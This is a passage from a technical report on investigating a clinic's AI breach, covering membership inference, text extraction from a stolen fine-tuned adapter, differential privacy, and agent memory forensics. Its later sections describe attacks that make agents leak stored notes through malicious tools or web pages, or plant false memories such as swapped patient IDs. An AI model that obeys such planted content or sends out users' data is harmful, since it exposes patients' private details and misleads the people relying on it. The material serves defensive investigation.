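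If the manifest is missing, someone may offer a flag as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this is unsound for large commercial models because nobody can measure the relevant false-positive rate. For a record $x$, that rate is

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D\setminus x)}\big[\text{the test flags } x \text{ in } f\big].$$

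The test's false positive rate for a record is how often it would flag that record if the developer had trained the same kind of model $f$ on the same data $D$ without it. Measuring this rate requires training many such models, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the data and couldn't afford the training.

Researchers usually estimate the false-positive rate from other records that they know the model wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimate can be wrong. Suppose that half of all models trained without $x$ happen to have a low loss on it, while no model has a low loss on any other record it wasn't trained on. A test that flags low losses then has a true false-positive rate of 50% for $x$, but the estimate from the other records is 0.

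The stand-in records may also differ from the disputed one. Articles written after the model's training ended cover newer events. Unpublished drafts avoid that problem, but other pages are less likely to mention them than published text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. If J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, she could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other pages mention him. Similarly, if a nurse's reply quotes a patient's message, a clinic's model might train on the reply alone and still look as if it had trained on the message.

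Attacks also raise false alarms on records that closely resemble a training record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this happens often and describe how a company could use it to discredit an auditor's evidence before a judge. If dozens of patients wrote to the clinic about lithium and tremor, an attack may flag one patient's message because the model trained on another's.

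This argument is weaker for a small fine-tuning job. Ilić and colleagues trained and tested each model in under an hour on one graphics processor. A clinic may know the rest of its training data and the exact settings, but not whether one batch was included. It can then train 99 adapters without that batch, each with a different random seed, and score the batch on all of them. If the batch scores higher on the real adapter than on all 99, a result like this would have at most a 1 in 100 chance had the batch not been used. At an hour per adapter, this takes about four days. The test fails if the clinic can't reproduce the original training setup, which is likely when the training records are missing.

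An investigator can bound a test's false-positive rate without retraining the model if the data's owner planted a record before training, drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of equally likely alternatives. The investigator ranks all the alternatives by the model's loss and checks whether the planted one is among the lowest $k$. A planted record that the model never trained on would land there only by chance, so the false-positive rate is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. For a code drawn from 1,000 possibilities, checking the lowest ten gives a rate of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues accept this test as evidence of training, along with watermarked text and the word-for-word extraction of long passages.

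Researchers can also choose at random which real records go into training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the training data. The published model had trained on the same data in the same order without the added documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

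Their results give some support to both sides. For documents that appeared once, training raised the inserted document's probability by more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, so training did leave a trace. Yet the standard comparison detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with a reference that no attacker would have. At those rates, if 5% of the candidates were training documents, 17% of the flagged documents would be correct identifications. When the researchers limited wrong identifications to 5% of the flagged list, the standard comparison identified no training documents.

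Groups of documents were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect the training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The matching was essential because training on some research papers also raised the probability the model gave to similar papers it had never seen. This general rise was larger than the extra rise from training on a paper itself, so without matched partners, an investigator would have mistaken it for proof that the model had trained on the unseen papers.

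The 3.8% doesn't estimate the risk from the clinic's adapter, since one appearance among 50 billion tokens leaves a much weaker trace than repeated training on 10,000 messages. Testing records as a group probably still works better for the adapter than testing them one at a time, so an organization that suspects an intruder of adding 200 false records to its training folder should test all 200 together against 200 similar records it knows were left out.

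### What a negative result is worth

At a detection rate of 17.6%, the test misses more than four in five training records. A record that escapes a flag is only slightly less likely to be one:

$$\text{odds after no flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-0.176}{1-0.01}\approx 0.83\times\text{odds before}.$$

If a record had an even chance of being in the training data, that chance falls to about 45% when the test doesn't flag it. In the clinic's audit, 8,240 of the 37,940 unflagged messages would be training messages, or 22%, compared with 25% before the test.

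A test can also miss training records because the investigator set it up badly. On the Llama-2 model trained on news with LoRA, a test using loss alone detected 1.9% of the training passages. In another experiment by Ilić and colleagues, replacing the correct base model with a smaller one cut the AUC from 0.895 to 0.789. The result can also depend on which part of a conversation the investigator tests. Lu and colleagues note that fine-tuning commonly computes the loss on the replies alone. If the clinic had trained that way, a test on the staff's replies might succeed even though a test on the patients' messages could find little.

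Later training can also weaken the trace a record leaves. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early in the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Lu and colleagues found that in fine-tuning runs with a constant learning rate, the records that came last were the easiest to detect. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that a record was not used if the record would have come at the start of training rather than the end.

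Before trusting a negative result, the investigator should run the same test on records known to have trained the model. If the test flags 99% of them, as EZ-MIA did after full fine-tuning, then failing to flag a record lowers the chance that it trained the model from even to about 1%. Without known training records, the test's detection rate is unknown, and a negative result can't support a finding that the data stayed out of the model.

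## How much training text a stolen model will reproduce

A membership test helps only an attacker who already has a text to check. The clinic's intruder may not have one, and may instead try to make the model write out patients' messages. Whether this works depends on the probability the model assigns to the exact words and on how many times the intruder can try.

### The number of tries it takes

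A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The chance $q$ that it outputs a particular continuation is the product of the chances of its tokens:

$$q=\prod_{t=1}^{m}p_\theta(x_t\mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the tokens of the continuation. Suppose the intruder loads the adapter and types "My hands have been shaking since the". If the model gives "lithium" a probability of 0.02, then "dose" 0.5, "went" 0.1 and "up" 0.1, the chance of getting all four words in one try is 0.0001.

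The intruder can try again. The chance that $n$ tries all miss is $(1-q)^n$, so to see the text at least once with probability $p$, the intruder needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

This formula comes from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024). With $q=0.0001$ and $p=0.95$, it gives 29,956 tries. The table compares a thief whose own computer produces 1,000 short outputs a second with someone using a chat service that allows 60 messages an hour.

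| Chance per try | Tries for 95% confidence | Thief with the weights | Rate-limited chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 17 | Under a second | 17 minutes |
| 0.01 | 299 | Under a second | 5 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 30 seconds | 3 weeks |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million | 50 minutes | Nearly 6 years |

The chat user would also leave 29,956 copies of the same question in the service's logs.

An investigator can calculate $q$ by running the known text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without generating any output. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the results agreed.

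Many published extraction tests check a single output from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Such a test can miss text that is easy to extract. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the greedy output matched the training text for 36 tokens and then diverged, because the correct token was only the second most probable. Random sampling produced the whole 50-token passage in 16.2% of tries, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

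Investigators can calculate $q$ and the number of tries with an open-source tool from Meta, which Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe in *PrivacyGuard*. They ran it on 10,000 Enron emails with Pythia-12B, an open model, using 50 tokens of each email as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. With random sampling, one try reproduced 2% of the targets, but 6.8% had a chance above 0.01 of being reproduced on each try, so 299 tries would be enough for each of them. They report no figures for emails outside the training data, so some of the 6.8% may be standard wording that any good model could complete.

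### Separating memorized text from predictable text

A model can output a training text without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately flawed test. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages pasted into the prompt. It correctly copied 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of those from outside it. Anyone who had tested only the training passages could have wrongly reported a 70% extraction rate.

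Their solution is a matched comparison, as in a membership test. The investigator scores the suspected records alongside controls, which are similar texts that were not in the training data, and counts a record as memorized only if its score beats a threshold set from the controls. Here the score can be $q$ itself.

The threshold comes from a conformal test, a statistical method that uses only the ranking of the scores. With $N$ controls and a chosen false-positive rate $\alpha$, the investigator computes

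$$K=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor$$

and uses the $K$-th highest control score as the threshold. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, $K$ is 10, so a record has to beat the tenth-highest control. A tie doesn't count.

If the record was not in the training data and resembles the 999 controls, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It beats the tenth-highest control only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. This holds however the scores are distributed, but the investigator has to fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the error rate before looking at any scores. With 999 controls, the lowest error rate the test can support is 0.1%.

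The 1% is an average over all the sets of controls the investigator might have drawn. If the controls are drawn independently, the true rate for a particular set of 999 will fall between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. Using more controls narrows this range.

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to Wikipedia, using OLMo 2 32B because its training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding continued it word for word.

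| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate expected without training | Share that predictability could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions could be false. The 5% estimate for longer passages is probably too high, because it relies on one control that turned out to contain text from the training data.

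Longer texts are reproduced less often, but they are better evidence that a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues tested for memorization using the probability the model gave each continuation instead of a yes-or-no match, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A 10-token continuation needed a probability of 0.95 to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089, because text outside the training data almost never reached even that. After subtracting the expected false positives, the test found memorization in 1.06% of the 10-token continuations and 2.64% of the 50-token ones.

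Control passages that turn out to be in the training data make the threshold too high. Cooper and colleagues found 12 of these among their 5,000 controls. Removing them raised the measured memorization of 50-token passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest error rate.

### Memorized text that sampling will never produce

Some memorized text is so improbable that an attacker would never see it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books from its training data. For each book, they used a newer book by the same author to set the probability above which a passage counted as memorized. For 50-token passages, these thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. An attacker would need about $3\times10^{21}$ tries to see a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, which at 1,000 tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

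By this measure the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 tries per passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that an attacker could realistically generate.

A thief with the weights can also generate text with beam search, which builds many continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Using about as much compute as 20 samples, a version of it returned 800 candidates per passage, and these covered 17.1% of the book to within five tokens of the original wording. Passages covering 2.3% of the book would not have appeared in 100,000 random tries. The formula for $n$ therefore gives the compute needed for random sampling, which is not the minimum needed for extraction.

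Memorized text that no search brings out may still let an attacker confirm a guess through membership inference.

### Testing the clinic's adapter

The clinic can run the matched comparison on its 10,000 training messages, with controls from the 30,000 live messages left out of training. It should test names, phone numbers and diagnoses rather than phrases like "Thank you for your help", because the aim is to find out which private details a thief could get.

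1. Mark every name, phone number and diagnosis in the 10,000 training messages.
2. Use the words before each detail as the prompt, in the format that the clinic used for training, and compute $q$ for the detail.
3. Do the same for at least 999 controls of each type, taken from the messages left out of training.
4. Set a separate threshold for each type, and keep the details that score above it.
5. Convert each remaining $q$ into a number of tries, and run a beam search as well.

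The clinic should choose controls from patients who have no messages in the training set and whose details don't appear in other patients' training messages. If a patient wrote several messages and one was in the training data, the model may have memorized the patient's name from it, so another message from that patient would be a contaminated control.

Each type of detail needs its own controls because some are much easier to guess:

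| Target | How it could score high without memorization | How to make the test fairer |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Local numbers share their first digits | Score only the digits that vary |
| Name | Some names are common, and a first name suggests a surname | Use full names and controls with equally common names |
| Diagnosis | The symptoms earlier in the message give it away | Score the name and diagnosis together, or the whole sentence |

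Memorization is easiest to tell from guessing when the data is a phone number. If seven digits are unpredictable, a blind guess has a one in 10 million chance of being right. A model that outputs the right digits with a probability of 0.0001 is 1,000 times more likely to be right than that. Diagnoses are the hardest, because they are short and a model could correctly complete "My blood sugar is high because I have" for most patients by guessing.

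Suppose 2,000 training messages each contain a phone number, and 140 of the numbers score above the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 20 would score that high by chance, so the best estimate is that the model memorized 120, or 6%. If 30 of the 140 have a $q$ of at least 0.00003, a thief who knew the right prompt would probably see each of those 30 within 100,000 tries.

The clinic can report that estimate, but a list of the affected patients is harder to defend. To keep the chance of even one false entry below 5% across 2,000 phone numbers, the clinic would need 39,999 controls, more than the 30,000 messages it has. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of false entries instead. With 999 controls, it could produce a list where that expected share is at most 5%, provided that at least 40 phone numbers beat every control.

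These results apply only to the prompts tested. A thief may extract less text than the tests did, because the thief doesn't know the words that came before each phone number, or more, because another prompt might work better.

### Prompting without knowing what to ask for

A thief who doesn't know what the messages contain can let the model's own changes guide the search. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compare the fine-tuned model with its base model at every token and exaggerate the difference. They choose each token according to

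$$\log p_{\text{new}}(x_t)=(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)-\beta\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t)+\text{constant},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and is normally 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "tremor" a probability of 0.03 and "the" 0.2, while the base model gives them 0.003 and 0.2. Squaring the first number and dividing by the second gives 0.3 for "tremor" and 0.2 for "the". The word that fine-tuning made more probable is now ahead.

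The method uses an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "It", without the usual chat format. Brzozowski and colleagues tried it on 20 LoRA fine-tunes of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained the fine-tunes on synthetic documents containing invented facts. Using 50 outputs per model, the method recovered several exact details, such as drug names and vote counts, from 16 of the 20 fine-tunes. It took 17 seconds on average.

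The clinic's intruder has everything this attack needs. But the invented facts recurred throughout sets of documents on a single subject, whereas a patient's phone number may appear in one message out of 10,000. Another result in the paper suggests how much this difference matters. A made-up expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 24.6% to 56% of the synthetic documents in four of the five sets. The attack produced her name at 0.31 to 1.02 times that rate.

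If a similar proportion held for a patient named in one of the clinic's 10,000 messages, the chance per output would be at most about 0.0001, and the thief would need about 30,000 outputs to see the name. This rough extrapolation suggests that details repeated across many messages, such as a doctor's name, would appear long before any one patient's name.

The thief would also have to tell real details from invented ones. Calling a phone number may confirm it, but there is no similar check for a diagnosis. The clinic should run this attack too and compare the outputs with its training messages, using messages left out of training as controls.

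### Training the stolen model further

Someone with the weights can also change them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, describe an attack called ReGap, which uses extra fine-tuning to bring back private details that the model no longer gives when asked directly. Earlier attacks of this kind needed some genuine private records to train on, but ReGap uses the model's own guesses:

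1. The attacker asks the model for the kind of detail wanted, such as people's email addresses, and collects several answers to each question.
2. The attacker discards answers in the wrong format and keeps the 50 that the model considers most probable.
3. The attacker trains a new LoRA adapter on those 50 answers, whether or not they are correct, and asks again.

Li and colleagues first trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then continued training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to extract. GPT-2 Medium still reproduced 42 of 100 target addresses, and 63 after ReGap. Across six models, the gain from ReGap ranged from 6 to 21 addresses per 100.

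Li and colleagues tested whether the extra training had only taught the model how Enron addresses are usually formed. They applied the same adapters to a copy of the model that had not been trained on the target pairs. It gave 13 of the 100 addresses both before and after the attack, so the gain depended on the earlier training. In a second test, the attacker used only names that were in neither the original training pairs nor the targets, and recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3%.

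ReGap probably poses less danger to the clinic's phone numbers than to email addresses. An address often contains its owner's name, which is why even the copy without the targets got 13 right. A phone number has no such connection to a name, and a diagnosis has little. When Li and colleagues paired names with random answers, recovery weakened sharply. ReGap also gained almost nothing on models that had undergone machine unlearning, which changes a model to behave as if it had never trained on certain data.

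The attack still matters for the clinic's estimate, because an adapter that gives the investigator few email addresses when asked may give the thief more after an hour of extra training. The investigator should repeat the extraction tests on a copy of the adapter that has had the same extra training.

### What the weight changes reveal

An attacker can learn something from an adapter without extracting any text. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell what kind of data had trained an adapter. The 36 adapters were all for one small model and were trained on 18 datasets in five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Each test used adapters from a dataset the classifier had not been trained on. With five fields, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

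| What the classifier used | Correct field |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% |
| The model's internal activity on 200 neutral prompts | 61% |
| The model's written answers to those prompts | 64% |

The result for the weights is weak because its margin of error, from 19% to 64%, includes the 20% expected from guessing. The written answers were more informative, and anyone who can ask the model questions can get them. The clinic's intruder already knows that the adapter came from a clinic, so identifying its field adds little. It would matter more if someone stole an unlabeled adapter from a contractor with many customers. Rane chose fields that differ widely and expects telling two medical specialties apart to be harder.

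*WARP* (2026) also works from weights, and estimates the mixture of fields in the training data. It doesn't recover individual records.

The most direct approach is to work backwards from the weight changes to the text that caused them. For a LoRA adapter, the thief already has those changes, since they are the product $BA$. But text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't adjust a draft by tiny amounts to fit the weights, as it can with an image. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoid this problem by searching a large collection of public text for documents that would have caused similar changes. They score a set of documents $\mathcal{B}$ by

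$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} g(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $g(x)$ is the change that one training step on document $x$ would make to the base model. The score is high when the documents together push the weights in the direction they actually moved.

The selected documents were good substitutes for the real training data, but not copies of it. A model trained on them classified news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data. In a test on web pages, a model trained on the selected documents did much better than one trained on random documents, even though the selected documents were hardly any closer in meaning to the real training texts. For the clinic, this kind of attack might find public posts about lithium and tremor, but not the patient's message.

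The attack is more dangerous if the collection the thief searches contains the real records. It got better at finding the real training data as that data's share of the collection rose from about 10% to 90%. The clinic's thief might search a set of stolen emails this way, although membership inference already serves that purpose.

Updates and checkpoints from training could reveal more than the finished adapter. Some organizations train a shared model without pooling their data, by having each site send only its updates. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that reconstructs text from such updates. The clinic's intruder has the finished adapter, which combines the effect of all 10,000 messages, and not the separate updates. If the clinic had trained its adapter jointly with other clinics, the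 investigator would need to check whether the intruder could also have captured the updates in transit. The investigator should also check whether the intruder could have copied any saved checkpoints, because they split the total change into smaller steps.

### What differential privacy would have limited

Every test so far measures what a known attack can do. Differential privacy sets a limit on all attacks, including future ones, but only if the clinic had used it during training. Besides adding noise, the training program limits how much any one record can affect the weights. The standard definition compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. For every set $S$ of possible results, a training method $M$ must satisfy

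$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the odds, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but usually makes the model less useful.

For the clinic, $D'$ would be the training set without the lithium message. The probability that any attack using the stolen adapter succeeds would then be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would have been if the patient had never written, plus $\delta$. The table assumes $\delta$ is 0.00001. Its last column concerns a phone number with seven unpredictable digits, which 1,000 blind guesses would find 0.01% of the time.

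| $\varepsilon$ | Most training records a membership test could detect at 1% false positives | Highest chance that 1,000 guesses include the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 8 | No limit | 30% |

Investigators learn little from an organization's statement that it used differential privacy unless it also gives $\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ limits how much the stolen adapter can reveal about a patient's record, even if the attacker uses beam search, ReGap or any other processing, because these methods use no information about the patient beyond what the adapter contains.

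The guarantee has gaps that matter in a breach:

- It usually protects one message, not one patient. For someone who wrote five messages, the multiplier is $e^{5\varepsilon}$, which is 148 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the allowance $\delta$ grows too.
- If a nurse's reply quoted the lithium message and was also in the training data, the two count as separate records.
- It doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, such as its medical subject.
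- It protects nothing in the training folder or the vector index.

An investigator can test a claimed guarantee, because a successful attack sets a minimum for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{true-positive rate}-\delta}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

If a membership test detected 17.6% of the clinic's training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 2.87. If the supplier had promised an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it would have made a mistake in training, unless sampling error explained the gap. A low result is much weaker evidence, because the attack may just have been poor. When Melis and colleagues ran two versions of the same membership attack on image classifiers, the stronger one gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of 2.37 and the weaker one a lower bound of only 1.11.

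## What an agent's memory gives away and passes on

The clinic's third store holds the assistant's notes on 1,200 patients in plain sentences, so an attacker can read them without reconstructing anything. An agent also writes new notes from old ones and acts on what it reads. A note that an attacker read or planted may have shaped later summaries and emails, so the investigator has to find those too.

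### What each kind of memory keeps

Agents store memories in at least four forms, which differ in how much they preserve about where an entry came from.

| Form | Example | What it keeps | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files | OpenClaw's daily notes | The text, with the date in the file's name | Whose words a line is based on |
| Vector entries | Facts in Mem0, an open-source memory system | The text and its embedding | The other notes the model read when it wrote the entry |
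| Profile summaries | A few paragraphs about the user, added to every chat | The gist of many conversations | Which conversation each sentence came from |
| Saved past tasks | A health-records agent's earlier work | The question, the agent's reasoning and the code it ran | Whether the answer was right |

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that memory systems often give little help in tracing where an entry came from or checking whether it is still valid. The memory system Mem0 also extracts facts from conversations and keeps updating its existing records, according to *MemPoison* (2026). An entry's current text may therefore differ from what an attacker saw.

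Old versions of a memory entry sometimes survive elsewhere. For *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) read Mem0's code and found a second, unencrypted database that keeps raw messages and the history of each entry. When a user deletes an entry, Mem0 writes the old text into that history.

*FORGETMENOT* tested five commercial assistants with invented users in June and July 2026. On average, the memory that users could view held about 20% less personal information than the assistants had stored.

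### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

Gruber and Hilgert found evidence in OpenClaw's files for most of the questions that an investigator would ask about an agent.

| Question | Where to look | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote to the agent? | Transcripts. Telegram messages carry the sender's name, user ID and the time | Not every channel adds these details |
| What did it know? | Daily notes, a long-term memory file and a profile of the user | The files show only their current contents |
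| What did it do? | Each tool call in the transcript, matched to its result by an ID | The runtime logs that could confirm the calls last only 24 hours |
| Did it act without a request? | Run histories of scheduled tasks | The list of tasks it delegated may lose entries after an hour |
| Why did it act? | The model's reasoning, in the transcript | Some model providers return only a summary |

Transcripts also record an agent's edits to its memory files, so an investigator can rebuild approximate earlier versions. Edits that a person makes directly to a file don't appear in the transcript. If a runtime log lists a tool call that is missing from the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

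The most serious gap is that OpenClaw doesn't save the full prompt that the model received at each step. An investigator can infer part of it, because the software automatically adds the long-term memory file to the prompt and instructs the agent to read the two newest daily files when a session starts. A note in Monday's file therefore probably reached every session until the agent had created two newer files. After that, a memory search could still have retrieved it.

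### Why a rerun may leave different traces

An investigator can usually repeat an action in ordinary software and expect the same files to appear. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every setting they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When asked for a reminder, it could create a scheduled job or edit a file of recurring checks. This happens because the model picks its words partly at random, its prompt changes as the memory files change, and outside services give different replies. Settings files, stored keys and folder layouts were the same each time, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this unpredictability as a limit on investigating AI systems in general.

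This affects how the clinic can explain an error. The assistant's note on the lithium patient ends with the false sentence "Has stopped taking it." To find out whether the assistant could have made that mistake without an attacker, the investigator can replay the original conversation 20 times. If the false sentence appears in three of the replays, the assistant could have written it unaided. If it never appears, the error rate could still be as high as

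$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14,$$

or 14%, at 95% confidence. An investigator who ran only one clean replay would have learned almost nothing.

### Drawing notes out by asking

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack on agents that save past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. The attacker asks for those examples in a form the agent can produce. For instance, a shopping agent may be unable to write a chat reply but can type the examples into the shop's search box, where an investigator who reads only chat replies would miss them.

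The researchers tested two agents, each with 200 saved records. Thirty prompts extracted 50 user questions from an agent that answers clinicians' queries about health records, and 26 from a shopping agent. The health agent retrieved four records per prompt, or 120 in total, but only 55 of them were distinct.

The attack extracted more records from a larger memory, but a smaller share of the total. With the same number of prompts, it extracted 31 records from the health agent when the memory held 50 (62%) and 59 when it held 500 (12%). It extracted 50 of 200 records when the agent searched by comparing spelling, but only 20 when the agent compared embeddings. If the clinic's assistant retrieves four notes per question, an attacker needs at least 300 questions to see a note on each of the 1,200 patients.

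MEXTRA works only if users share one memory. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each memory to a single user, which stops one user from asking for another's notes. The paper's own attack uses a malicious tool instead. An agent often includes remembered details in its requests to outside tools, such as a patient's conditions when it books a medical appointment. A malicious tool can reply in a way that leads the agent to look up more memories and send those too.

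In simulations with agents running GPT-5-mini, this attack took 80.0% of the stored records when users triggered the tool without limit, and 47.0% when they triggered it only 20 times. It could also leave instructions in the agent's memory that restarted the extraction later. The investigator should examine what the agent sent to each tool. Inspecting the tool is less reliable evidence, because its developer can change how it behaves on the server at any time.

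A web page can play the same role as a malicious tool. Paul (2026), a software developer, demonstrated this in *The Memory Heist* in July 2026 against Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude draws on a daily summary of the user's conversations and can search the full history. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, but it could still follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a fake security check that got Claude to follow links in an order that spelled out the user's details. His server recorded his own name, employer and hometown, while the chat looked normal.

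Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the attack, reports that Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself. The company fixed it by stopping the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. Willison adds that the site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. An investigator who opened the page in an ordinary browser would not have seen it, so the agent's record of the pages it received is better evidence.

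### Planting an entry that acts later

An attacker can also plant false information in an agent's memory to take effect later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a travel page with hidden text that names a fake company as the official emergency booking service, and saves this as a fact. A month later, when the user may have forgotten the page, their flight is canceled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

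The false entry doesn't have to look like a command. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a document describes re-entering a password at a certain web address as standard procedure, and the agent saves that as company policy. The study tested OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, in two steps, first checking whether the agent had saved the false entry, then asking a related question in a new session to see whether the entry changed the answer. An investigator needs evidence for both steps, since finding a planted entry in memory doesn't show that the agent ever used it.

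MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary questions, works on agents that reuse past tasks. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health-records agent. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under patient B's ID. The agent accepts the claim and saves its reasoning to memory with the question. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the claim, until the saved question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still sends the agent to patient B. When a colleague later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this record as an example and looks up patient B instead.

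Across the tests, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a bad record, and 76.8% of later questions on the target triggered the false reasoning. The second figure depends on conditions that favored the attacker, since all users shared one memory that started with four records or none. When the researchers raised the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patient IDs fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. But the success rate for swapping medications, on a different hospital dataset, fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, so more questions from other users don't reliably protect an agent.

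*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the planted records as "short, plausible, and hard to audit". Searching the saved questions is easier once the investigator knows how the attack works. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to flag any question suggesting that one patient's data was under another's ID, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

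*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which needs only one message. The message contains text on a chosen topic, so that later questions on that topic retrieve the stored entry, and a string of characters optimized to push the model toward a fixed answer. On a memory system called MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the entry for 46.5% of later questions on the topic and gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On another system, MemGPT, the attack succeeded 18.1% of the time.

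InjecMEM assumes that the attacker can run the agent's model and that the memory keeps messages word for word. The first condition is hard for most attackers to meet, but the clinic's intruder has the adapter and needs only the base model. The intruder may not even need the adapter, because a string that Tian and colleagues optimized on one 7-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on a fine-tuned copy. The clinic probably doesn't meet the second condition, because its assistant shortens conversations into notes and would likely drop a meaningless string.

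Commercial products have had this problem too. The networking company Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the false guidance carried over into every project and session, even after a reboot. Anthropic changed the software in version 2.1.50. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a security researcher got an older Claude model to save false information in 5 of 10 attempts. In all 10, the model's reasoning included a warning about a possible attack or a question about whether to save the information. An investigator who finds such a passage in a transcript still has to check whether the agent saved the entry.

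### Following one note through the clinic's records

To trace an entry, the investigator finds everything the agent wrote or did after reading it, then repeats the search for each new item. Let $P(d)$ be everything in the prompt when the agent produced item $d$, whether $d$ is a summary, a note or an email. Starting with $T_0$, which contains only the compromised entry, each round gives

$$T_{i+1}=T_i\cup\{d : P(d)\cap T_i\neq\emptyset\}.$$

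The trace ends when a round adds nothing. In practice, the investigator takes these steps:

1. Record the entry's text, ID and writing time, and find the conversation it came from.
2. List every session in which the agent read the entry, and who was using it.
3. List everything the agent saved, sent or changed in those sessions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new item.
5. Search the other stores and backups for copies of every item.

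Suppose the clinic's assistant shares its memory among users, and the log shows that it retrieved the lithium note for the attacker. The original conversation shows that the false sentence in the note was the assistant's own mistake, so the attacker stole the note but didn't plant it. The log also lists 14 sessions in which the assistant read the note.

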